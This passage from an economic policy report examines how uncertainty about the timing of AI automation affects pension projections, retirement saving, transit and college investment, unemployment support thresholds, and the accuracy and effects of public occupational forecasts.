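If α is zero and β is 0.5, a 4 percent fall this year leads to an expected fall of 2 percent next year and 1 percent the year after. Automation could produce the opposite pattern, with a slow decline while recruits stay away and a collapse once employers adopt the machines. A large random shock could cause such a collapse, but the formula doesn't make a collapse more likely as the technology improves.

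Social Security, the American public pension, also depends on future workers, because it gets most of its money from a tax on their pay. Its actuaries make 75-year projections. *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (Social Security Administration, 2026) states that there is no consensus on how much AI will raise productivity growth or for how long. The actuaries therefore rely mainly on historical trends, and assume long-run productivity growth of 1.63 percent a year and unemployment of 4.5 percent, both unchanged from 2025.

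They also assume that workers' total compensation will stay constant as a share of the economy. If automation shifts income from wages to profits, payroll tax revenue will grow more slowly than they expect. Their more optimistic scenario combines faster productivity growth with 3.5 percent unemployment, and the more pessimistic one combines slower growth with 5.5 percent. Neither combines fast growth with high unemployment, as rapid automation could.

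Social Security's trustees raised their productivity forecast for the next decade by 0.05 percentage points a year. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, finds the increase unpersuasive, partly because the trustees themselves conclude that it is too early to know how AI will affect productivity. The change improves the program's 75-year balance by 0.10 percent of taxable pay, compared with a total deficit of 4.42 percent.

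Canada's chief actuary, Billig, includes rapid technological change, with AI as an example, among the risks to the country's public pension in *Measuring Impacts of Systemic Risks on Canada Pension Plan Sustainability*. Britain's Pensions Regulator published an AI plan in 2026, but it deals with how pension schemes should use AI, according to Mayer Brown's *AI in Pensions* (2026). In its 2026 funding statement, the regulator tells trustees to watch for risks to the employers that support their schemes. Hartley and Wilmer's *Cyber risk and the employer covenant* quotes cyber risk, climate and sustainability as examples from the statement.

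### Reasons to save more or less

People who save for their own retirement face a similar problem. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that know everything about the economy except when a powerful form of AI will arrive. When it does, productivity grows faster and AI takes over human work. Households have a reason to save more if they expect to lose their wages, and less if they expect to share in the growth.

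Uncertainty itself can also increase saving. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year in the first half of a career and is equally likely to earn $20,000 or $100,000 a year in the second half. Assume savings earn no interest and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The best plan is to save about $11,200 a year in the first half, even though average pay in the second half is still $60,000. Someone sure of earning $60,000 throughout would save nothing. Economists call the extra amount precautionary saving.

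That plan will be wrong whether pay falls or rises. Someone who knew which was coming would save $20,000 a year before a fall or borrow $20,000 a year before a rise.

Some prominent people see little point in saving for retirement. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI would soon make it unnecessary, advice that American financial experts called dangerous (Noude, 2026, *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*). In July, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed with Musk's prediction of abundance (Raw Story, 2026, *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings*). The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, by contrast, has stopped saving because he expects AI to cause a catastrophe (Wilkins, 2026, *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*).

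Both arguments justify saving nothing only if the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and will spend the second half of their life retired with no other income. If they are sure to need their savings, they should save $30,000 a year. If there is an 80 percent chance that abundance or catastrophe will make the savings useless, they should still save $10,000. A commenter replying to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) likewise argued that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

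### What workers plan to do

The share of American workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 percent in December 2024 to just over 10 percent a year later, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026). Using the same survey, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* that the share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11 to 21 percent. After adjusting for income, recent saving and other characteristics, they found that worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect this.

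That is the reverse of precautionary saving. Some of the worried workers may already have been short of money or expected to be soon. In 2025, people who were worried about AI and could afford less than the year before were especially likely to expect to save less. Chapleau and colleagues point out that people can save as a precaution only if they have money to spare and do not expect to lose their jobs soon. Someone who expects to lose a job within months has less time to build up savings than someone who expects to keep it for ten years.

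The result is only limited evidence about pensions. The survey covers about 1,300 heads of household, only a small number of whom were worried about AI. Respondents reported what they expected to do, and nobody checked what they later saved. Chapleau and colleagues also define saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who planned to move money from a bank account into a stock fund might have reported saving less.

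Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, in *Threats of AI?*, found the opposite pattern in Luxembourg. Workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other technology contributed more to voluntary pension plans, mainly in groups with less stable jobs. Pension contributions are a better measure of retirement saving than answers to a general question about the coming year. The countries also differ, and American workers under financial strain may have been less able to save.

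Neither study separates uncertainty about when machines will arrive from pessimism about jobs.

Evidence about retirement dates is also mixed. In a 2026 survey, 69 percent of American employers said that workers were delaying retirement, but the employers mainly blamed inflation, according to InvestmentNews' *Workers delaying retirement as economic anxiety grips employers* (2026). Since ChatGPT's release, more older workers have been leaving the occupations most exposed to AI, according to a Boston College economist's research described in the Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026). These departures look more like job losses than voluntary early retirement, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Workers over 55 in AI-exposed jobs face new reality*, so they are better evidence of displacement than of fear about the future.

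Workers who don't know when they will lose their jobs also don't know how long they have to save. Someone who starts work at 27, plans to retire at 67 and expects to live to 87 has two years of work to pay for each year of retirement. If automation ends that career at 60, the person has only about 1.2 years of work for each year of retirement.

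## Public investment in transport, education and worker support

A city can't resell a rail tunnel or adjust its plans every few years, as a pension fund can with its contributions. The tunnel takes years to plan and dig, and the city then has to maintain it for decades. Governments also set budgets long before they spend the money, so they often have to choose before they can learn much about how automation will develop. They can bear the risk more easily than a student or a small employer because they can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers, but they still can't recover money spent on trains that run empty.

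### Driverless cars in twenty-year plans

Congress requires more than 400 regional bodies, called metropolitan planning organizations, to write 20-year transportation plans. Erick Guerra, who teaches city planning at the University of Pennsylvania, read the plans the 25 largest had in place in spring 2014. Only Philadelphia's mentioned driverless vehicles, in a sidebar about how uncertain the technology was, according to Government Technology. The planners Guerra interviewed were following the technology closely. They left it out of their plans because they were unsure how it would develop and what it meant for their daily investment decisions, according to a summary by his school, PennDesign.

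Leaving driverless cars out of a plan amounts to assuming that they will arrive late or change little. In *New Research*, Guerra (2015) expected them to reach city streets despite technical, legal and political setbacks.

Planners paid more attention to driverless vehicles in later plans. *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning* examined how 52 planning organizations handled them. Twelve had developed policies on matters such as infrastructure, safety and data-sharing. Most only mentioned the main issues and emphasized the uncertainty, and many recently adopted plans still left driverless vehicles out. Discussing the uncertainty doesn't help a region decide whether to build a railway unless the plan also identifies which projects the region would drop or postpone if driverless cars came early.

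Opponents of public transport were much more confident about when self-driving cars would arrive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that the cars would be on the market within ten years and would probably be a dominant form of travel within twenty. It called streetcars, light rail and subways obsolete.

In 2014 voters in Pinellas County, Florida, considered a plan to expand bus service by 65 percent and open the way for light rail. Morris reports in *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision* that state senator Jeff Brandes compared it to designing "the pony express in the world of the telegraph". Voters rejected the plan. Streetsblog's *Tampa Republican* (2014) points out that opponents of light rail had used the same tactic for decades, with "personal rapid transit" as the technology of the future. Brandes's argument is also weak against buses,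 because they wear out after about a dozen years and the county could then stop replacing them.

Bryan Mistele, chief executive of the traffic data company Inrix, argued that Seattle's $53 billion light rail expansion could be obsolete by the time it was finished, according to Streetsblog's *No, Driverless Cars Won't Make Transit Obsolete* (2016). Seattle's voters approved the expansion anyway. Nashville's voters rejected a transit plan in 2018, and TransitCenter's *Robot Cars vs. Transit* (2018) attributes the defeat partly to messaging about driverless cars. But TransitCenter campaigns for public transport, and it does not estimate how many votes the messaging changed.

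Some opponents would have voted no anyway. Randal O'Toole of the Cato Institute acknowledged to The New York Times that he had considered transit wasteful long before people got excited about driverless cars. Driverless cars gave him another argument for that view. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence that uncertainty about driverless cars has deprived cities of much public transport.

### Build the line now or wait

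Suppose a city can build a rail line for $1 billion. The line's benefits are worth $1.9 billion if driverless cars arrive late but only $600 million if they arrive early, and the two cases are equally likely. Building now gains the city $250 million on average. If the city knew when the cars would arrive, it would build only in the late case and gain $450 million on average, so not knowing costs it an average of $200 million.

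If the city can wait five years and will know the outcome by then, it has a 50 percent chance of building and gaining $900 million. At a 5 percent discount rate, waiting is worth about $350 million today, $100 million more than building now.

This assumes that a line that opens five years later will also stay useful five years longer. But the cars won't arrive any later because the city waited, so passengers lose those five years of service for good. Suppose that in the late case the cars arrive in thirty years and the line is worth nothing after that. Its $1.9 billion of benefits then come to about $124 million a year, and the first five years are worth $535 million today. Paying $1 billion in five years costs $784 million in today's money. In millions of dollars, waiting gains an average of

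0.5 × (1,900 − 535 − 784) ≈ 290.

Waiting is still slightly better than building now. But if the late date is only twenty years away and the benefits still total $1.9 billion, each year of service is worth about $152 million. Waiting then gains only $228 million, so the city should build now. Building now and waiting are equally good when a year of service is worth about $142 million.

Rising construction costs can also make waiting a mistake. In the thirty-year case, the advantage of waiting disappears if the cost of building rises 2 percent a year faster than other prices. The city may learn little during the five-year wait. A city that postponed its decision in 2014 would still have been unsure in 2019, when members of the public could try Waymo's robotaxis near Phoenix but not yet in San Francisco.

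The $600 million figure matters too. Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities* (2014) argues that a dense city doesn't have room for every train passenger to travel by car, however well the cars drive themselves. If the line would be worth $1.1 billion even with early driverless cars, the city should build it regardless of when they arrive. The argument about space is strongest in city centers and much weaker in suburbs with wide roads.

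Building in stages can reduce the cost of waiting. Suppose the city spends $150 million on bus lanes that provide half of the rail line's service for five years. In the thirty-year case, this service is worth about $268 million if the cars don't arrive within those five years. The bus lanes therefore add about $118 million to the gain from waiting, bringing it to roughly $408 million. Building in stages helps only if the early stages are useful by themselves, which rules out projects such as a tunnel that can't be used until it is finished.

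### College places and retraining

Colleges that are unsure of future demand can sometimes lease space before deciding whether to build. Suppose a college could put up a building for computing students for $40 million, or lease space for five years for $12 million and then build only if the students keep coming. If there is a 50 percent chance that they will, leasing first costs an average of $32 million, ignoring interest. Building now is cheaper if the chance is above 70 percent. Colleges can also give classrooms to another department fairly easily, but it is much harder to reassign a lecturer who has spent a decade on one subject.

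Applications are a poor guide to how many university places a country will need. The 2026 fall in computer science enrollment, for example, is weak evidence about demand for programmers in 2030. A government that cuts places whenever applicants are worried about jobs could cause a shortage of graduates if the worry proves temporary. Graduates' pay and job vacancies are better evidence of what employers want, but they also reflect the current market.

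Retraining programs have the same problem over a shorter period. In its *AI Disruption Plan*, the think tank Third Way calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption. This is true only if employers still need the new skills when the course ends. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* advises governments to support several retraining routes instead of one and to strengthen unemployment insurance. Spreading the money limits the loss if machines take over one of the new occupations.

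In its policy framework for the US economy, the AI company Anthropic (2026) describes the results of traditional government retraining programs as mixed, but reports that shorter courses connected to specific employers and sectors have raised participants' incomes significantly. Short courses also waste less time and money if automation comes early. But an employer that is hiring now may not still have those jobs in ten years.

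Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 and the insurance covers half the difference, the government pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. It pays nothing if the worker keeps the old job, so nobody has to choose an occupation or predict when jobs will be automated.

Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets enough people back to work to pay for itself, through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also can't help people who don't find a new job, so it would be least useful if AI caused mass unemployment.

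### Money that waits for a threshold

Several recent proposals would release support automatically when conditions get bad enough. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption caused by AI passes set thresholds. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. It would let people claim benefits for a year, instead of the usual maximum of 26 weeks, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

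Anthropic proposes different responses to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and above historical peaks. The unemployment rate was 4.3 percent when it published its framework in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment*.

A whole occupation can collapse with little effect on the national unemployment rate. The United States has roughly two million heavy-truck drivers in a labor force of about 170 million. If all of them became unemployed, the rate would rise only from 4.3 to 5.5 percent. If translators' pay rates fell by half, the unemployment rate might not change at all, because they would still have work. Anthropic therefore suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and workers' share of national income. Measures for single occupations would be more sensitive, but household surveys include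 so few translators that estimates for them fluctuate from month to month.

OpenAI's version depends even more on the data, because someone has to decide how much of the disruption AI caused. The West Coast longshoremen's guarantee of 1960 required a similar judgment about why hours had fallen. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by recommending better support for people who lose a job for any reason. This is a sensible rule for cash benefits, since a laid-off translator has to pay rent whether AI or a recession caused the layoff.

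The cause of unemployment matters for rules that would restrict AI, because unemployment can reach 10 percent for other reasons, as it did in 2009. Anthropic would support regulations that manage the pace of displacement if disruption reaches that level and exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a financial interest in how high governments set this threshold.

Thresholds are useful only if the money arrives quickly. Since 1970, a US program has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states took months to put such extensions into effect because their computer systems were old. Anthropic wants to expand individual investment accounts now, without waiting for a threshold, because they take years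 to grow. An account opened with $1,000 at birth that earns 5 percent a year holds only about $2,400 at age 18.

Unemployment insurance was not designed for large, prolonged disruptions, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes two programs because a rise in unemployment might be temporary or permanent. One would give people displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The other would start by paying everyone a small cash benefit, financed by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase this benefit if jobs became permanently scarce, but it would still need to tell a permanent loss of jobs from a long recession, and the two can look alike for years.

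| Approach | When it works best | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | The project pays off whatever the date, or delay is expensive | The project's value under early and late automation |
| Wait | Useful news is likely soon, and people lose little meanwhile | The cost of delay, and trials that will settle the question |
| Build in stages | Each stage is useful by itself | Results from each stage before the next one starts |
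| Release money at a threshold | Support can start and stop quickly | A prompt measure that follows the harm closely |

### Uncertainty and investment in AI

Uncertainty about automation may also reduce investment in AI itself. The research group Epoch AI examined this in *GATE* (2025) using a model of the world economy. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to make people as well off as possible over time. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which makes the economy grow.

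In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each level of automation needs. In another version, the planner considers several possible paths that look identical at first, but on some of them automation stops before AI can do every task. The planner chooses the investments that give the best average outcome, weighted by the chance of each path, and rules out a path once AI improves past the point where automation would have stopped on it.

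*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a planner who faces equal odds that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks or could reach 100 percent. It also assumes that AI research returns less to investors than to society. Together, these assumptions reduce initial investment in AI from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The assumption about research makes almost no difference by itself, so uncertainty seems to explain most of the fall.

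The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The basic version implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho consider its growth predictions far too aggressive. The model has one benevolent planner instead of competing companies, and leaves out regulation and the slow spread of technology through firms. Full automation always turns out to be possible in the model, so the planner's caution is always a mistake in hindsight. The planner also dislikes risk, and the published figures don't separate the effect of this risk aversion from the effect uncertainty would have on a planner who cares only about averages.

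A city waiting for driverless cars can learn by watching companies test them elsewhere, but GATE's planner learns only by training larger AI models, so it learns more slowly when it invests less. If real investors behave similarly, doubts about automation could delay its adoption in many kinds of work.

### When uncertainty is a poor excuse

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now. This is right for any policy that would be worth its cost on every plausible automation timeline, since waiting for better forecasts would only delay the benefits. One such policy is replacing the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits. They failed in the pandemic, and the next recession will test them again even if AI progress stalls. Better labor statistics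 would also be useful on any timeline, and would make it easier to set thresholds.

But fewer policies meet this standard than their supporters suggest. Anthropic recommends tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them to new roles, but acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms. It also warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a permanent loss of jobs harder to deal with, because they tie people's income more closely to employment. Wage insurance has had conflicting results in the United States, Canada and Germany, so it is unclear whether it works at all, and a better automation forecast wouldn't settle that. Tawil recommends designing and piloting both wage insurance and applied training. A pilot costs little compared with a national program, and a government can start one without knowing when automation will arrive.

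## Whether public forecasts could reduce the costs

Besides preparing for several possible dates, a government could pay for better forecasts to reduce the uncertainty. In the earlier example of a career that lasts either four or thirty years, someone who knew the date before choosing would be about $38,750 better off on average. A real forecast can recover only part of that, and only if it is accurate enough to justify a change of plan and gives a date for the occupation the person is considering. The person also has to see it before committing, and believe it.

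### How accurate a forecast has to be

Suppose a forecaster predicts either early or late automation and is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who trains only when the prediction is "late" gains about $56,500 on average. That is $14,900 more than they would gain by training without a forecast, but less than 40 percent of what perfect information would add. A forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time adds nothing, because the person would do better on average by training even after a prediction of "early." In this example, forecasts help only if they are right more than about 67 percent of the time.

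The most famous estimates of automation risk come from Frey and Osborne. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) explains that Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether machines could fully automate each of 70 jobs. They then used nine measures of the social skill, creativity and dexterity that jobs require to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. About 47 percent of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent. The estimates concerned what machines could do, not what employers would do, and Frey and Osborne did not commit themselves to a date, but many people took the result to mean that 47 percent of jobs would disappear.

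*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's estimates with what happened to 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. The low-risk group did best, as Frey and Osborne would have expected, but they would also have expected the high-risk group to do worse than the moderate-risk group.

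That order depends on one occupation. Broady and colleagues gave every occupation equal weight, and the number of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131 percent. Without that occupation, high-risk occupations would show an average fall of about 6 percent, the same as moderate-risk ones.

A student choosing one occupation needs more than a difference in averages. Employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations (58 percent) and 8 of the 16 low-risk ones (50 percent), so a high-risk rating barely helped identify which occupations would shrink. This test is rough, though. The pandemic disrupted many of these occupations, and Broady and colleagues' 70 occupations are not a typical sample, because they came from lists of the jobs most and least suited to Microsoft's AI assistant. Five years may also be too short a period for the test.

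Frey and Osborne did get some occupations right. They gave telemarketers a 99 percent chance of automation, and their number fell by 51 percent in those five years. Official forecasters had expected telemarketing jobs to grow by 7 percent between 2010 and 2020, but almost half of them disappeared.

The official forecasters have a better record overall. They correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time between 2014 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. But total employment grew by about 11 percent over roughly the same decade, so someone who predicted growth for every group would also have done well. The Cleveland Fed (2026) notes that the projections are not designed to predict the sudden emergence of new technologies, which is when workers would most need them.

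### Exposure scores without dates

Researchers have since produced many more exposure scores. Steele and Cruz compared seven, including their own, and found that the scores rank jobs differently. The table shows the two highest-ranked occupations for six of the seven.

| Basis of the score | Highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|
| Researchers' judgments of 70 jobs, extended by a statistical model (Frey and Osborne) | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
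| Online workers' ratings of suitability for machine learning | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Overlap between job tasks and AI patents | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| Survey answers on which human abilities AI applications could supply | Genetic counselor, financial examiner |
| An AI model's ratings of which tasks AI could automate | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
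| Recorded use of Claude and ChatGPT (Steele and Cruz) | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The scores also conflict on whether education protects people. Frey and Osborne rated low-paid jobs as the most at risk, while the four newest scores in the comparison tend to show higher exposure for better-paid and more complex jobs. A teenager deciding whether to go to college could find support for either choice.

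Steele and Cruz deal with this by averaging five of the scores. They find that healthcare practice, which includes doctors, nurses and therapists, offers the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Averaging reduces the effect of any one method's quirks, but it can't give a date because none of the five scores contains one.

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combine five outside scores to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The Bureau warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or the probability of adoption, and that low exposure doesn't mean an occupation is safe. Three of the five scores assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, so even students who used the categories as soon as they came out were relying partly on assessments of technology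 that was three years old.

Exposure scores have been poor forecasts so far. The economist Gad Levanon tested two of them against changes in employment and found correlations of +0.28 and +0.05. If exposure led to job losses, the correlations should be clearly negative. Broady and colleagues likewise found that employment grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where Microsoft's assistant was most applicable, and fell by about 1 percent where it was least applicable. Levanon concludes that the scores measure displacement risk poorly, not that AI is having no effect.

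Other evidence is more favorable to the scores. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The Stanford finding about workers aged 22 to 25 also supports the scores, although older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that these patterns are descriptive and do not establish how much of the difference AI caused. If AI is the cause, a forecast for a whole occupation could reassure students about a field that has stopped hiring beginners.

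### Two sets of numbers for 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) and Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are two public sources that give dated figures for particular occupations. In August, the Bureau extended its ten-year outlook to 2035. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines and later scores for accuracy. Five professional forecasters with strong records also take part in the Hub and must explain their reasoning.

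The table compares the Metaculus figures, which date from December 5, 2026, with the Bureau's. Forecasters give the outcome a 50 percent chance of falling within the Metaculus range. The Bureau's figures for particular kinds of work cover the wider group each occupation belongs to.

| Change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | Metaculus median | Metaculus range | Forecasters | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
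| All jobs | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 61 | +3.5% |
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 | +7.3% (computer and mathematical) |
| Services sales representatives | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | 45 | −1.4% (sales) |
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 | +8.0% (healthcare practitioners and technical) |

The two central figures for total employment differ by almost 10 million jobs. Yet the Bureau's figure lies within the Metaculus range, so Metaculus forecasters consider it plausible.

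The two organizations are also answering different questions. The Bureau describes its projections as a scenario, not a forecast. It assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so its method can't project mass unemployment. It acknowledges that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It has no data on how AI would affect productivity in different industries, and considers guessing too speculative.

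Metaculus also asked what would happen if AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level. Under that assumption, the median forecast for the change in total employment by 2035 rises from −2.2 percent to +0.7 percent. Further progress in AI therefore seems to account for only about half of the gap between the two organizations' forecasts. The rest could reflect the continuing spread of today's AI, the chance of a recession, or different views about population and retirement. Slightly different groups of people answered the two questions, so the split is approximate.

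Metaculus has an advantage over exposure scores because its forecasters can consider adoption as well as capability. Teachers have high exposure scores, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline in their numbers because parents and schools will want people in classrooms. Warehouse workers have low scores because their work is physical, yet the forecasters expect robots to displace more of them by 2035.

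Metaculus also gives figures for intermediate years. Its median forecast for software developers is a fall of 1.4 percent by 2027, 6.7 percent by 2030 and 10.4 percent by 2035. These figures are about as close as any public source comes to an adoption date for a particular occupation.

A forecast that stops in 2035 could still help someone whose career could last until the 2070s decide whether to train. In the career example, training pays for itself if machines take more than about nine years to arrive, so a reliable forecast for the next nine years would be enough to make the decision. Deciding on more expensive training would require a longer forecast.

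Forecasters are far from that kind of reliability, as their range for software developers shows. They see a one in four chance that almost a third or more of the jobs will disappear, and a one in four chance that employment will grow by about 5 percent or more. Metaculus also covers only 15 occupations, not including truck drivers or translators, while the Bureau's handbook for job seekers covers about 600.

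### How five groups of forecasters differ

People might trust some forecasters more than others, so it matters whether different kinds of experts agree. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In most of their results, they group the AI company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

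The table gives each group's median forecasts of labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. These include forecasts for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Participation was about 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 after rapid AI progress | Yearly economic growth, 2045–49, after rapid AI progress |
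|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts differ less than public arguments about AI might suggest. AI experts expect faster economic growth than economists do if AI progresses rapidly, but almost the same labor force participation. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6 percent chance, economists 14 percent, and the public 18.1 percent.

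Forecasts differ much more within each group than between the groups. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts of workforce participation in 2050 after rapid progress, the 10th percentile was about 45 percent and the 90th about 65 percent. Participation of 45 percent would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce, while 65 percent would be higher than today. Believing economists rather than AI experts therefore resolves little of the uncertainty.

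The groups differ more about where the jobs will be. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects care and service work to grow from 46 percent of the labor force to 57 percent by 2050. AI experts expect about 50 percent, and the public expects a fall to 42 percent. If the economists are right, people who acted on the typical public view would avoid the kind of work that will grow most.

Karger and colleagues also asked people to rank occupations by how employment would change by 2030. The economists were most optimistic about personal care, personal service, health and military jobs, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Their rankings had no visible relationship with a leading exposure score, and barely changed when the economists assumed rapid progress. But each person ranked only ten of 43 broad groups, so the results for any one group are based on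 few answers.

### Whether people would believe a forecast

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read that advanced AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to their views on policy. They may not have believed it, or they may have thought the same policies were right whatever the date. They also had no money at stake in giving an opinion, and might take a date more seriously if they were about to spend $150,000 on training.

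News about risk seems to change some attitudes. *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh, found that when American workers revised their estimates of how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, they also changed their support for redistribution and their intention to join a union. Perhaps people are persuaded more by a risk to their own jobs than by a forecast of when automation will affect society as a whole.

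Employers may respond only partly. After researchers corrected the German tax advisers' beliefs about automation, the advisers' firms changed their training plans but not short-term hiring. The most relevant test would follow people who were choosing an occupation and had received a forecast with dates for it, but none of these three experiments did so.

A credible short-term forecast might mainly reassure workers, who probably overestimate their risk of losing their jobs to AI over the next two years. In a 2026 study by Hartley and co-authors, workers put that risk at 20 percent, on average. If they were right, and if American workers are typical, about 34 million people in the United States would lose their jobs to AI within two years. Employment in the 18 flagged occupations reported by Bloomberg Tax, which had about 10 million jobs in total, fell by 0.2 percent in a year. The figures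 are not strictly comparable, because total employment can hold steady while many individuals lose their jobs, and AI has improved since May 2025. But those two factors probably don't explain so large a difference.

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* suggests that workers already in a declining occupation could gain fairly little, on average, from advance warning. It used American occupational handbooks from 1986 and 2018 to identify declining occupations, then followed Swedish workers in them. On average, these workers lost at most 2 to 5 percent of their earnings between 1985 and 2013, so most must have found ways to adapt, even without much warning. But some may have lost far more than the average, the declines happened over decades, and workers in countries with less support may do worse. The figure also leaves out young people who could have used a forecast to avoid these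 occupations.

### Sending everyone to the same field

Even an accurate forecast could do harm if too many people believed it and crowded into the same field. The Bureau's projections already reach students, parents and career counselors, and state agencies use them to decide which training to fund. The Bureau projects that the number of nurse practitioners will grow by 41 percent by 2035, the fastest growth of any occupation. Forecasts on Metaculus also favor healthcare, as do Steele and Cruz.

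Suppose pay in a field will be $80,000 if 1,000 people train for it and will fall by $20 for each additional person. A forecaster who ignores how people will react publicly predicts $80,000. The forecast attracts 2,000 people, so pay falls to $60,000. If the forecaster then predicts $60,000, only 1,000 people train and pay returns to $80,000. Each forecast is wrong because people believe it and use it to decide whether to train.

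The forecaster can avoid this by allowing for people's reaction to the forecast. If each extra $20 of expected pay attracts one more person, a forecast of $70,000 brings in 1,500 people, and pay is then $70,000. Nobody knows how strongly people will react, so the first few forecasts would miss, but forecasters could learn from those misses and from enrollment figures published alongside each new forecast. In Palazzo's model of training choices, newcomers cancel only a little over a fifth of the pay rise in a growing field, so the advice to enter it would still be good.

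### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast of early automation could also help bring it about if it caused a shortage of trained workers and employers responded by buying machines sooner. The evidence for this effect in trucking is weak.

The opposite reaction is at least as plausible. If a warning keeps newcomers out of an occupation and automation arrives later than predicted, people who ignored the warning will earn more because they face less competition. Critics may then call the forecast alarmist, even if the risk was real and people were right to respond to it.

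Researchers could measure these reactions. American states prepare their own employment projections from the national ones, so some could add automation forecasts a year before others. If enrollment, pay and orders for machines then changed only in the states that published early, the forecasts would be the likely cause. The states would have to choose the order at random, or at least without considering their local job markets.

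### Losing the chance to insure

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that news can leave everyone worse off on average if it reveals too early who will suffer a loss. People can insure one another against a loss only while they don't know who will suffer it.

Suppose two occupations have the same number of workers, all earning $100,000. Machines will take over one occupation next year and cut its workers' pay to $20,000, but nobody knows which one. If the workers in both occupations agree to share their income equally, each is guaranteed $60,000. Without the agreement, each faces an even chance of $100,000 or $20,000. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, that gamble is worth about as much to a worker as a guaranteed $44,700.

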